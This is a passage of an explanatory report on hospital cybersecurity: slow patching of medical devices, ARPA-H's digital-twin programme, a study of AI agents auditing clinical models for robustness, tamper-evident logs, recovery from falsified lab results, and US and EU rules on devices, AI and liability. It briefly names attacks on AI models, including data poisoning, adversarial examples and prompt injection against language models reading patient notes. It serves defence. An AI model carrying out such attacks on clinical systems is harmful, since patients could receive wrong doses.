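Most of these controls assume that the underlying software has no unpatched flaws, but hospital software often does. Andrew Carney, who manages a patching programme at the US health research funding agency ARPA-H, explains why in *A pro explains how to UPGRADE patch management in healthcare* (Hurley, 2024). He says that someone may have to walk to each device to update it, and that even a vendor-approved patch may disrupt other companies' equipment in that particular hospital. Few hospitals have spare equipment for testing patches first.

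Hospitals can't simply install fixes for medical device software themselves. An infusion pump often runs on the same kinds of software as an office computer, but a bad update to the pump can injure someone. *Software Patches for Medical Devices* (2020), from the American patient safety organisation ECRI, advises against patching a medical device, or a workstation that controls one, unless the manufacturer has given specific guidance to do so.

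Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues (2025), in *Patching Up*, interviewed 23 people at nine healthcare organisations and three device makers and collected the update practices for 25 devices. They found patching so laborious and costly for both sides that they doubt the conventional approach can succeed without overwhelming healthcare. Nine healthcare organisations are a small sample, but the complaint matches Carney's.

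Some devices will never get a patch. MITRE's *Managing Legacy Medical Device Cybersecurity Risks* (2023) explains that hospitals keep using equipment after its maker has stopped supporting it, because it still works and patients need it. Some devices on sale today already fit its definition of a legacy device. The remaining option is to change what surrounds these devices, as in the title of Zorz's (2026) interview with Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven, *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*. In practice, that means a separate network, fewer permitted connections and sometimes, as with the Contec monitor, no network at all.

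Hospitals can patch their servers sooner than their devices. An interface engine has no patient attached to it, and the hospital can test an update on a second copy while the first keeps running. Patching the engine protects every result that passes through it. Patching servers first matters because the known attacks on Mirth and OpenEMR targeted servers. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reports the health department's view that available data on hospital incidents do not show that attackers commonly get in through device flaws. Like Verizon's breach figures, those data leave out tampering that nobody noticed.

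### The 491-day figure

The figure of 491 days often appears in discussions of this delay. In June 2026 Siemens Healthineers, which makes scanners and laboratory equipment, said that hospitals take that long on average to apply critical security updates to equipment. Hodson (2026) published the statement with its footnotes, and the footnote for this figure cites IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025), a Washington think tank's essay that proposes using AI to find and fix software flaws.

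Miles Brundage did not measure the delay he gives in his essay. He includes the figure in a list of hospital statistics and appears to have taken it from slides that ARPA-H prepared in 2024 for organisations interested in its patching programme. Neither the essay nor the company's statement specifies which hospitals, devices or updates the average covers, or when it was measured.

Siemens Healthineers was announcing its own contract under the same ARPA-H programme, so the number had passed from the agency to an essay and then to one of the agency's contractors. Three documents repeat it, but they probably all rely on one source. The average can also mislead, because a few devices that wait five years for an update can raise it well above the typical delay.

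A patching delay of roughly this length is believable. ARPA-H writes that health technology can take more than a year to patch at scale, compared with days or weeks for consumer products from careful vendors, and Carney also spoke of "a year plus". But both statements come from the same agency, and a hospital would do better to measure its own delay. It needs only the date of each critical update and the date the last affected device received it.

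### What UPGRADE is trying to build

ARPA-H's UPGRADE programme aims to secure vulnerable equipment in days instead of months. The agency's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* lists ten teams and an initial commitment of up to $43 million.

The central idea is a digital twin, a software copy of a hospital's devices and network on which staff can try an update before they install it. A complete system would work roughly like this:

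1. Software lists the hospital's devices and matches them with known flaws.
2. Emulators, programs that imitate the devices, run the real device software in a simulated network.
3. Other tools look for further flaws and prepare a fix, which may be a patch or a change to the network.
4. The system tests the fix on the twin and predicts what it would interrupt.
5. Hospital staff decide whether and when to install it.

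The teams approach the fourth step differently. Galois, a software company, wants to prove mathematically that a change preserves every critical function in its model of the hospital. In a $6.9 million first phase, Siemens Healthineers is simulating patients, staff and machines to find the hours when an update would disrupt care least. Clinical staff sometimes postpone updates because they fear the effect on their work, and this scheduling addresses that cause of delay, which better software alone would not.

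A test on a twin is only as reliable as the twin is accurate. If the emulated pump handles a lost connection differently from the real one, the update may pass the test and fail on the ward. Building accurate twins requires the manufacturers' help, and ARPA-H's *UPGRADE Questions and Answers* says that obtaining their permission will be integral to the work. The programme's public descriptions give targets but no measured reduction in patching time yet.

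### Testing models before use

A hospital that buys a risk model usually gets figures for its accuracy on ordinary data, but few hospitals have anyone who could test how it responds to tampering. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tried using AI agents to do this testing.

Each agent received a trained model, a patient dataset and written instructions with the steps of each test, but no working code. It had to write the programs, run them and file a report within 40 turns. The six models to audit predicted either breast cancer from cell measurements or death in intensive care, using methods that ranged from simple regression to decision trees trained to resist attack. The audit combined four scores from 0 to 1:

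score = 100 × (0.35a + 0.25m + 0.20c + 0.20b)

Here a measures how well the model keeps its accuracy when its inputs change slightly, and b measures how far a patient's data must change before the prediction flips. The score m falls if an outsider can tell whose records the model was trained on, which is a privacy risk, and c shows whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their audits correctly, at total costs of about $12 and $8 respectively. GPT-4o, an older model from 2024, completed 11 of 18 and cost $27. In five of its failures it stopped without filing a report, and in another it submitted an empty file. In the seventh, it got all four parts right but added them up wrongly, reporting 34.84 instead of 56.84. This kind of failure is the most worrying because the report looks finished, and a similar error that raised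 the total could pass a weak model. A hospital can easily guard against it by recalculating the total in a spreadsheet.

The agents showed they could follow detailed instructions, but they did not have to work out which attacks mattered. Eniolade also left out data poisoning, neural networks and language models. To attack the tree-based models, the agents used a simpler stand-in model to find harmful changes, so a tree model's perfect score of 1.0 may mean either that it resisted the attack or that the changes found with the stand-in were ineffective.

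The scoring formula needs more caution than the agents. Eniolade bases the first of the four scores, a, on the fall in AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If small changes reduced a perfect model to guessing, a would still be 0.5. With full marks on the other three scores, the total would be 82.5, and a total of 80 or more is rated "production". A hospital should therefore read the four scores separately and set a minimum for the first.

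Hospitals can run a simpler test of the whole path without any AI expertise. In a copy of the system that treats no real patients, staff plant 100 known errors, including wrong doses, wrong units and false laboratory values, and record which checks catch each one. The results show whether the checks fail independently. If they do, and three checks miss 10, 20 and 50 of the errors, about one error should get past all three. If ten get past, the second and third checks caught nothing that the first missed, and staff can probably identify the shared source of the failures from the list of missed errors.

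### Finding out what changed

When tampering does get through, the hospital has to reconstruct who changed what. An intruder with an administrator's rights may be able to edit the log as well as the record. A tamper-evident log makes such edits visible by linking its entries. Each new entry gets a fingerprint

h(n) = H(h(n − 1), entry n)

where H is a function that turns any text into a short number and gives a completely different number if a single character changes. Someone who alters entry 500 would have to recalculate every fingerprint after it. An intruder who controls the log server can do exactly that, so the hospital should copy the latest fingerprint every hour to a system with different administrators. The log still can't show whether the person who used a doctor's login was the doctor.

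Investigators can use the time window in the log to trace affected patients. If an intruder controlled the interface engine from Monday to Thursday, staff would compare every result from those days with the laboratory's copies. For each mismatch, they would look for orders and doses based on the false value. Patients on the anticoagulant enoxaparin would be among the first to check, because they may be bleeding. A patient whose false result led to no treatment can wait, but staff should still tell the doctor, who may have ruled out a diagnosis because of it.

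Meanwhile, the hospital may be able to switch off the affected function and leave the rest running. It can withdraw an agent's permission to write orders but let it keep summarising notes, or stop the EHR from filling in pump settings and have nurses type them by hand. Vendors have to build these switches in advance, and staff need to know when a function is off. Doctors who are used to kidney warnings may assume an order is safe when no warning appears, so the ordering screen should show a clear notice that the check isn't working.

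Restoring the data takes more care than after ransomware. Replacing the whole EHR with last week's backup would remove the false creatinine but also a week of genuine results and orders, and any backup made during the attack contains the false value too. The hospital should first rebuild the compromised server, which may otherwise keep altering results while staff correct them. It is then better to correct single entries from the laboratory's copies and keep the false ones visible but marked as wrong, so that later readers can understand why the man got the dose he did.

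### The risks of working on paper

Sometimes nobody can tell which data is false, so the hospital has to stop using the EHR altogether. This protects patients from altered results but exposes them to other mistakes.

Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, searched 80,381 safety reports and found 76 that described an incident linked to an EHR outage. Of these, 37 involved laboratory orders or results and 11 involved ordering or giving medication. Many involved information that didn't reach the right person or confusion over a patient's identity. In 35, the hospital had no outage procedure or staff had not followed the one it had. Only 21 reports described a procedure that worked as intended.

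These numbers don't measure how often outages cause medication errors, because staff struggling with paper charts have little time to file reports. They do show the weak points, with the laboratory at the top of the list. A hospital that disconnects its systems because of a falsified result will depend heavily on results that are telephoned or handwritten.

KFF Health News reported in 2024 on two nurses who said they had nearly made medication errors during the ransomware attack on Ascension, a large US hospital chain. One, in Wichita, nearly gave a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because of confusing paperwork. The other nearly gave a critically ill patient the wrong drug when she could not scan it as usual. With paper records, the doctor treating the woman with pneumonia would also get no digoxin warning, and would have to remember the interaction or ask a pharmacist.

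Shutting everything down is a poor response to one suspicious value. It makes sense when the tampering is widespread or ongoing and staff can't isolate it. Even then, a medication list printed from the EHR after the attack began may contain false data, so the hospital should keep printouts or a read-only copy from before the attack.

Practice helps with the procedural failures that Larsen and colleagues found. A report covered in *Healthcare sector faces persistent supply-chain security, identity management challenges* (Geller, 2026) recommends that doctors and nurses train for cyberattacks as firefighters train for major blazes, even if they expect attacks to be rare. In most such drills, staff rehearse for an outage. A hospital could add a drill in which the screens work normally but a single result is wrong, and record how long staff take to find the error and whom they call.

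### An order of work for a small hospital

A rural hospital with two IT staff can't do all of this. *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), from ASPR, the US health department's emergency preparedness office, recommends that organisations with limited resources focus on multi-factor login (a second proof of identity besides the password), a list of their equipment, prompt patching and an incident plan. These steps mainly prevent break-ins. The hospital needs a few more to protect against altered data, and most of them cost little because they restrict existing systems instead of adding new ones.

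Outside help is also available. In October 2026 the US government launched a programme of free cybersecurity assistance for rural hospitals, according to Geller (2026), in *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*. A sensible order would be:

1. List every system and device that can change a result, a rule or an order, and who maintains it.
2. Require multi-factor login for the EHR, the interface engine and all remote access, including the vendors'.
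3. Take the EHR's servers, the interface engine and medical devices off the public internet wherever possible, and move pumps and monitors to a separate network.
4. Patch servers first, then devices as their manufacturers advise.
5. Limit AI tools to reading records and writing drafts.
6. For a handful of high-risk drugs, confirm the deciding laboratory result with the laboratory before the first dose.
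7. Twice a year, practise working on paper and tracing one false result.

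## Duties of makers and hospitals under law and sector guidance

US law spells out few of those steps for hospitals. Its most specific security duties apply to medical device makers, and much of the software that recommends drugs isn't legally a medical device.

### When decision support counts as a device

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. According to the FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026, software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these conditions:

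1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a published guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

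The FDA thinks a clinician in a hurry can't do that review, so software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition. The care of the woman with pneumonia could involve both software that meets the conditions and software that doesn't.

| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Warns that clarithromycin interacts with digoxin | Not a device |
| Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin | Not a device |
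| Lists guideline treatments for adults with pneumonia | Not a device |
| Suggests one antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | No enforcement, if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Detects sepsis and alerts staff | Device |
| Watches hourly oxygen and heart rate readings for deterioration | Device |
| Judges the risk of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote | Device |

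The fourth row shows the main change from the 2022 version. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, recounts complaints that the old version imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third condition, but the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if it meets the other conditions.

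A company can therefore sell a drug-recommendation tool without FDA clearance if the tool offers a doctor several reasonable options and shows the reasons for each. An added feature that reads a continuous glucose sensor is a device. An agent that places active orders would be hard to fit under the third condition, because no clinician judges the recommendation before it becomes an order. Software that advises patients directly is also a device, and a state waiver like Utah's can't change federal law.

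None of the four conditions concerns how easily someone could tamper with the software. The FDA recommends that software flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input values, which would help with a blank creatinine field but not with a false creatinine value of 2.3. The fourth condition also relies on clinicians being able to review the advice, and the neurocritical care experiment showed that misleading AI advice can often get past their review. Practice Fusion's pain alert, which presented a menu of treatment options, closely resembled software that the guidance leaves unregulated.

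### Section 524B and the guidance on it

Since 29 March 2023, companies that apply to market a "cyber device" in the US have had to comply with section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines a cyber device as one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly, so a USB port that technicians use only for servicing is enough.

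FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, explains how makers can comply. The word "should" in the guidance marks a recommendation, so a maker can choose another method that satisfies the law.

| Subject | What the law requires | What the FDA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure | A threat model and security tests |
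| Components | A list of software components, including commercial and open-source ones | Each component's level of support, end-of-support date and known flaws |
| Updates | Fixes on a justified regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks | A timeline, and an estimate of how fast fixes can reach devices |
| Newly found flaws | A plan to monitor and address them, including a procedure for disclosure | Named staff, regular testing and a way to tell customers |

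A threat model describes how an attacker could target each part of a system and what would stop the attack. The FDA suggests that makers assume an adversary controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or replay messages. B. Braun's pump accepted unsigned data from the network, a flaw the company would very likely have avoided if it had designed the pump on this assumption.

In the guidance, the FDA also says that makers should assess how easily someone could exploit a flaw, because past data can't show how likely an attack is. Makers often respond to a reported flaw by pointing out that they know of no attacks, but the FDA doesn't accept this as reassurance.

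A hospital could search the component list to find products that contain the Mirth engine under another name. But the law only requires makers to give the list to the FDA, so a hospital may have to ask for its own copy. Section 524B also requires makers to make fixes available, but it doesn't require anyone to install them.

DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance mandates no specific technical measures. The February revision mostly aligned it with new quality rules for device makers. Failing to maintain secure processes or provide the required updates is still a prohibited act under the same statute.

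### AI threats in a draft from 2025

The February guidance covers devices that contain AI, but the FDA set out the threats specific to AI in a separate draft in January 2025. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by a law firm that advises device makers, lists them:

- data poisoning;
- model evasion, which includes the use of adversarial examples;
- model inversion and theft, in which an attacker reconstructs training data or copies the model;
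- leaks of data;
- exploitation of overfitting, a model's tendency to depend too closely on its training examples;
- manipulation of a model's biases;
- performance drift, a decline as the model's data changes.

Prompt injection is not on this list, although it may be the easiest attack on a language model that reads patients' notes. The recommended defences include adversarial training, checks for altered training data, and continuous monitoring of performance.

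In July 2026, FDA's page for *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) still labelled it a draft and "Not for implementation". Comments closed in April 2025 after 48 submissions. Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* suggested that the final version might not appear until late 2026.

Makers can't safely ignore the draft in the meantime. Hogan Lovells reports that the FDA is asking dramatically more questions about AI security, including data poisoning, though the firm gives no count.

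### Voluntary guides for hospitals that buy AI

The most specific advice for buyers comes from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry advisory body that the government recognises. Its cybersecurity group has almost 500 members, including hospitals, insurers, device makers and public agencies.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026) introduces a guide to AI suppliers, published on 15 April. The council asks hospitals to investigate suppliers before buying, keep their risk ratings up to date and require openness in contracts. Hospitals should also look for hidden dependencies, such as a subcontractor or an open-source model inside a product. The council says that many healthcare organisations work from incomplete or outdated lists of suppliers, and that suppliers do not report some AI risks.

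A second guide, released on 1 June, deals with oversight inside the hospital. According to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026), it covers data poisoning, adversarial attacks and model drift in systems ranging from older risk models to agents. The guide focuses on cybersecurity, and hospitals following it should keep a broader programme for AI's other risks. John Riggi, the AHA's cybersecurity adviser, called it a "must-read" for hospitals and vendors.

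Both guides are voluntary, but a hospital can make their advice binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract. The most useful terms for protecting against tampering would require the supplier to name the underlying model, announce every change to a rule or model, and hand over logs after an incident. A large hospital chain may be able to insist on such terms, while a rural hospital usually has to sign what the supplier offers. In court, a patient's lawyer could also cite the guides as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

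### HIPAA

The HIPAA Security Rule is the main binding security rule for US hospitals. It covers electronic patient data in any system, including software that the FDA doesn't regulate. It requires hospitals to assess their risks, record activity in their systems and protect data from improper alteration, so it covers integrity attacks.

The HIPAA Security Rule leaves most security methods to the hospital. Encryption, for example, is "addressable", so a hospital can choose not to encrypt if it documents why encryption would not be reasonable and adopts a reasonable alternative where one exists. A hospital that sends unencrypted HL7 v2 messages across its internal network may therefore be complying with the rule.

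In January 2025 the health department proposed a much stricter version. It would make nearly all the measures compulsory, including encryption, multi-factor login and separated networks, and would generally give hospitals 15 days to patch critical flaws once a fix exists. That deadline looks unrealistic without a broad exception, because patches for some devices are delayed by a year or more. The proposal is not binding unless it is finalized, and hospitals would then have 240 days from publication of the final rule to comply.

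### European rules

The EU defines medical devices differently. In 2017 its highest court ruled that software is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications or excessive doses. The digoxin interaction warning that the FDA does not regulate can therefore be a regulated product in the EU, and its maker then has to address information security in the design.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. Makers must protect these systems against attempts to alter their outputs, and the Act mentions data poisoning and adversarial examples. The version adopted in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028, and a month later it proposed removing medical devices from the direct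 scope of most high-risk requirements. A maker should plan for the 2027 date unless a change has become law.

### Who is responsible for a manipulated dose

Suppose an intruder exploits an unpatched interface engine and changes the man's recorded creatinine from 2.5 to 1.0, and he bleeds after a double dose of enoxaparin. The intruder is the most to blame but will probably never be caught, so the man's lawyers would consider who else could be held liable.

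To win against the doctor, they would generally have to show that a reasonable doctor would have acted differently. That is difficult if the false result looked ordinary, and easier if the previous day's 2.5 was next to it on the screen. The hospital might argue that it could not have foreseen the crime, but that defence would be weak if CISA had already listed the flaw as one that attackers were using. The engine's maker might be responsible for the flaw, although US courts disagree about when software counts as a product under liability law. The dosing software calculated correctly, so a claim against its maker would have to argue that the software should have flagged such a sudden drop.

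The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, published its own framework on 29 October 2026 for who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which can make a customer pay for losses the vendor would otherwise bear. The framework builds on the AMA's earlier advice about governing clinical AI, according to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026).

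The AMA's main argument is that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of AI's development and deployment is beyond their control, according to Vaidya's (2026) summary in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Two weeks later, Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that doctors also want to be shielded from liability for AI mistakes.

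A vendor could argue that its software is not regulated as a device because a doctor can review each recommendation. If doctors were not responsible for that review, the fourth condition would protect nobody. Broadly shielding doctors from liability could also hurt patients, who would have to prove what went wrong inside a company's software, often without access to its logs.

Dividing responsibility according to who controls what suits tampering cases better than either extreme. A doctor can notice a contradiction on the screen but can't patch an interface engine. The threat of a lawsuit won't help anyone spot a false value that looks normal. The AMA has an interest in limiting its members' liability, and its framework doesn't bind any court.

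A new EU directive on product liability will strengthen patients' claims against makers of software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows courts to consider a product's cybersecurity when deciding whether it was defective, and a maker can't reduce its liability to the patient just because an intruder exploited the defect.

### Old devices, unregulated software and unreported tampering

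Section 524B applies when a company submits a device to the FDA, so it did not automatically cover equipment already in hospitals, such as GE's central stations. It covers an older device if the maker later needs the FDA's permission to modify it. The FDA keeps its general authority over the safety of older devices, and it recommends that makers' plans include models they no longer sell but hospitals still use. Neither that authority nor the recommendation helps much if the maker has gone out of business.

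Some of the most exposed software is not legally a medical device. The Cures Act generally excludes programs that only store, transfer, convert or display patient data, which is most of what an EHR or an interface engine does. The known attacks on Mirth and OpenEMR therefore targeted software that section 524B generally doesn't cover. HIPAA still requires the hospital to protect the data in these systems, but it doesn't require their makers to provide a component list or timely patches.

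Reporting rules are also poorly suited to altered data. A device maker must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions. If a nurse notices a doubled infusion rate before it harms the patient, the hospital may not have to report it to the FDA. No equivalent duty applies to decision support software outside the device definition, even when a patient dies.

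HIPAA's breach rule applies when an intruder gets into the EHR, but it concerns unauthorised access to data and its use or disclosure. The hospital's notice must describe the kinds of information involved, but the hospital need not say whether any results were changed. A search of public reports for falsified creatinine values could therefore find none, even if several hospitals had discovered them.
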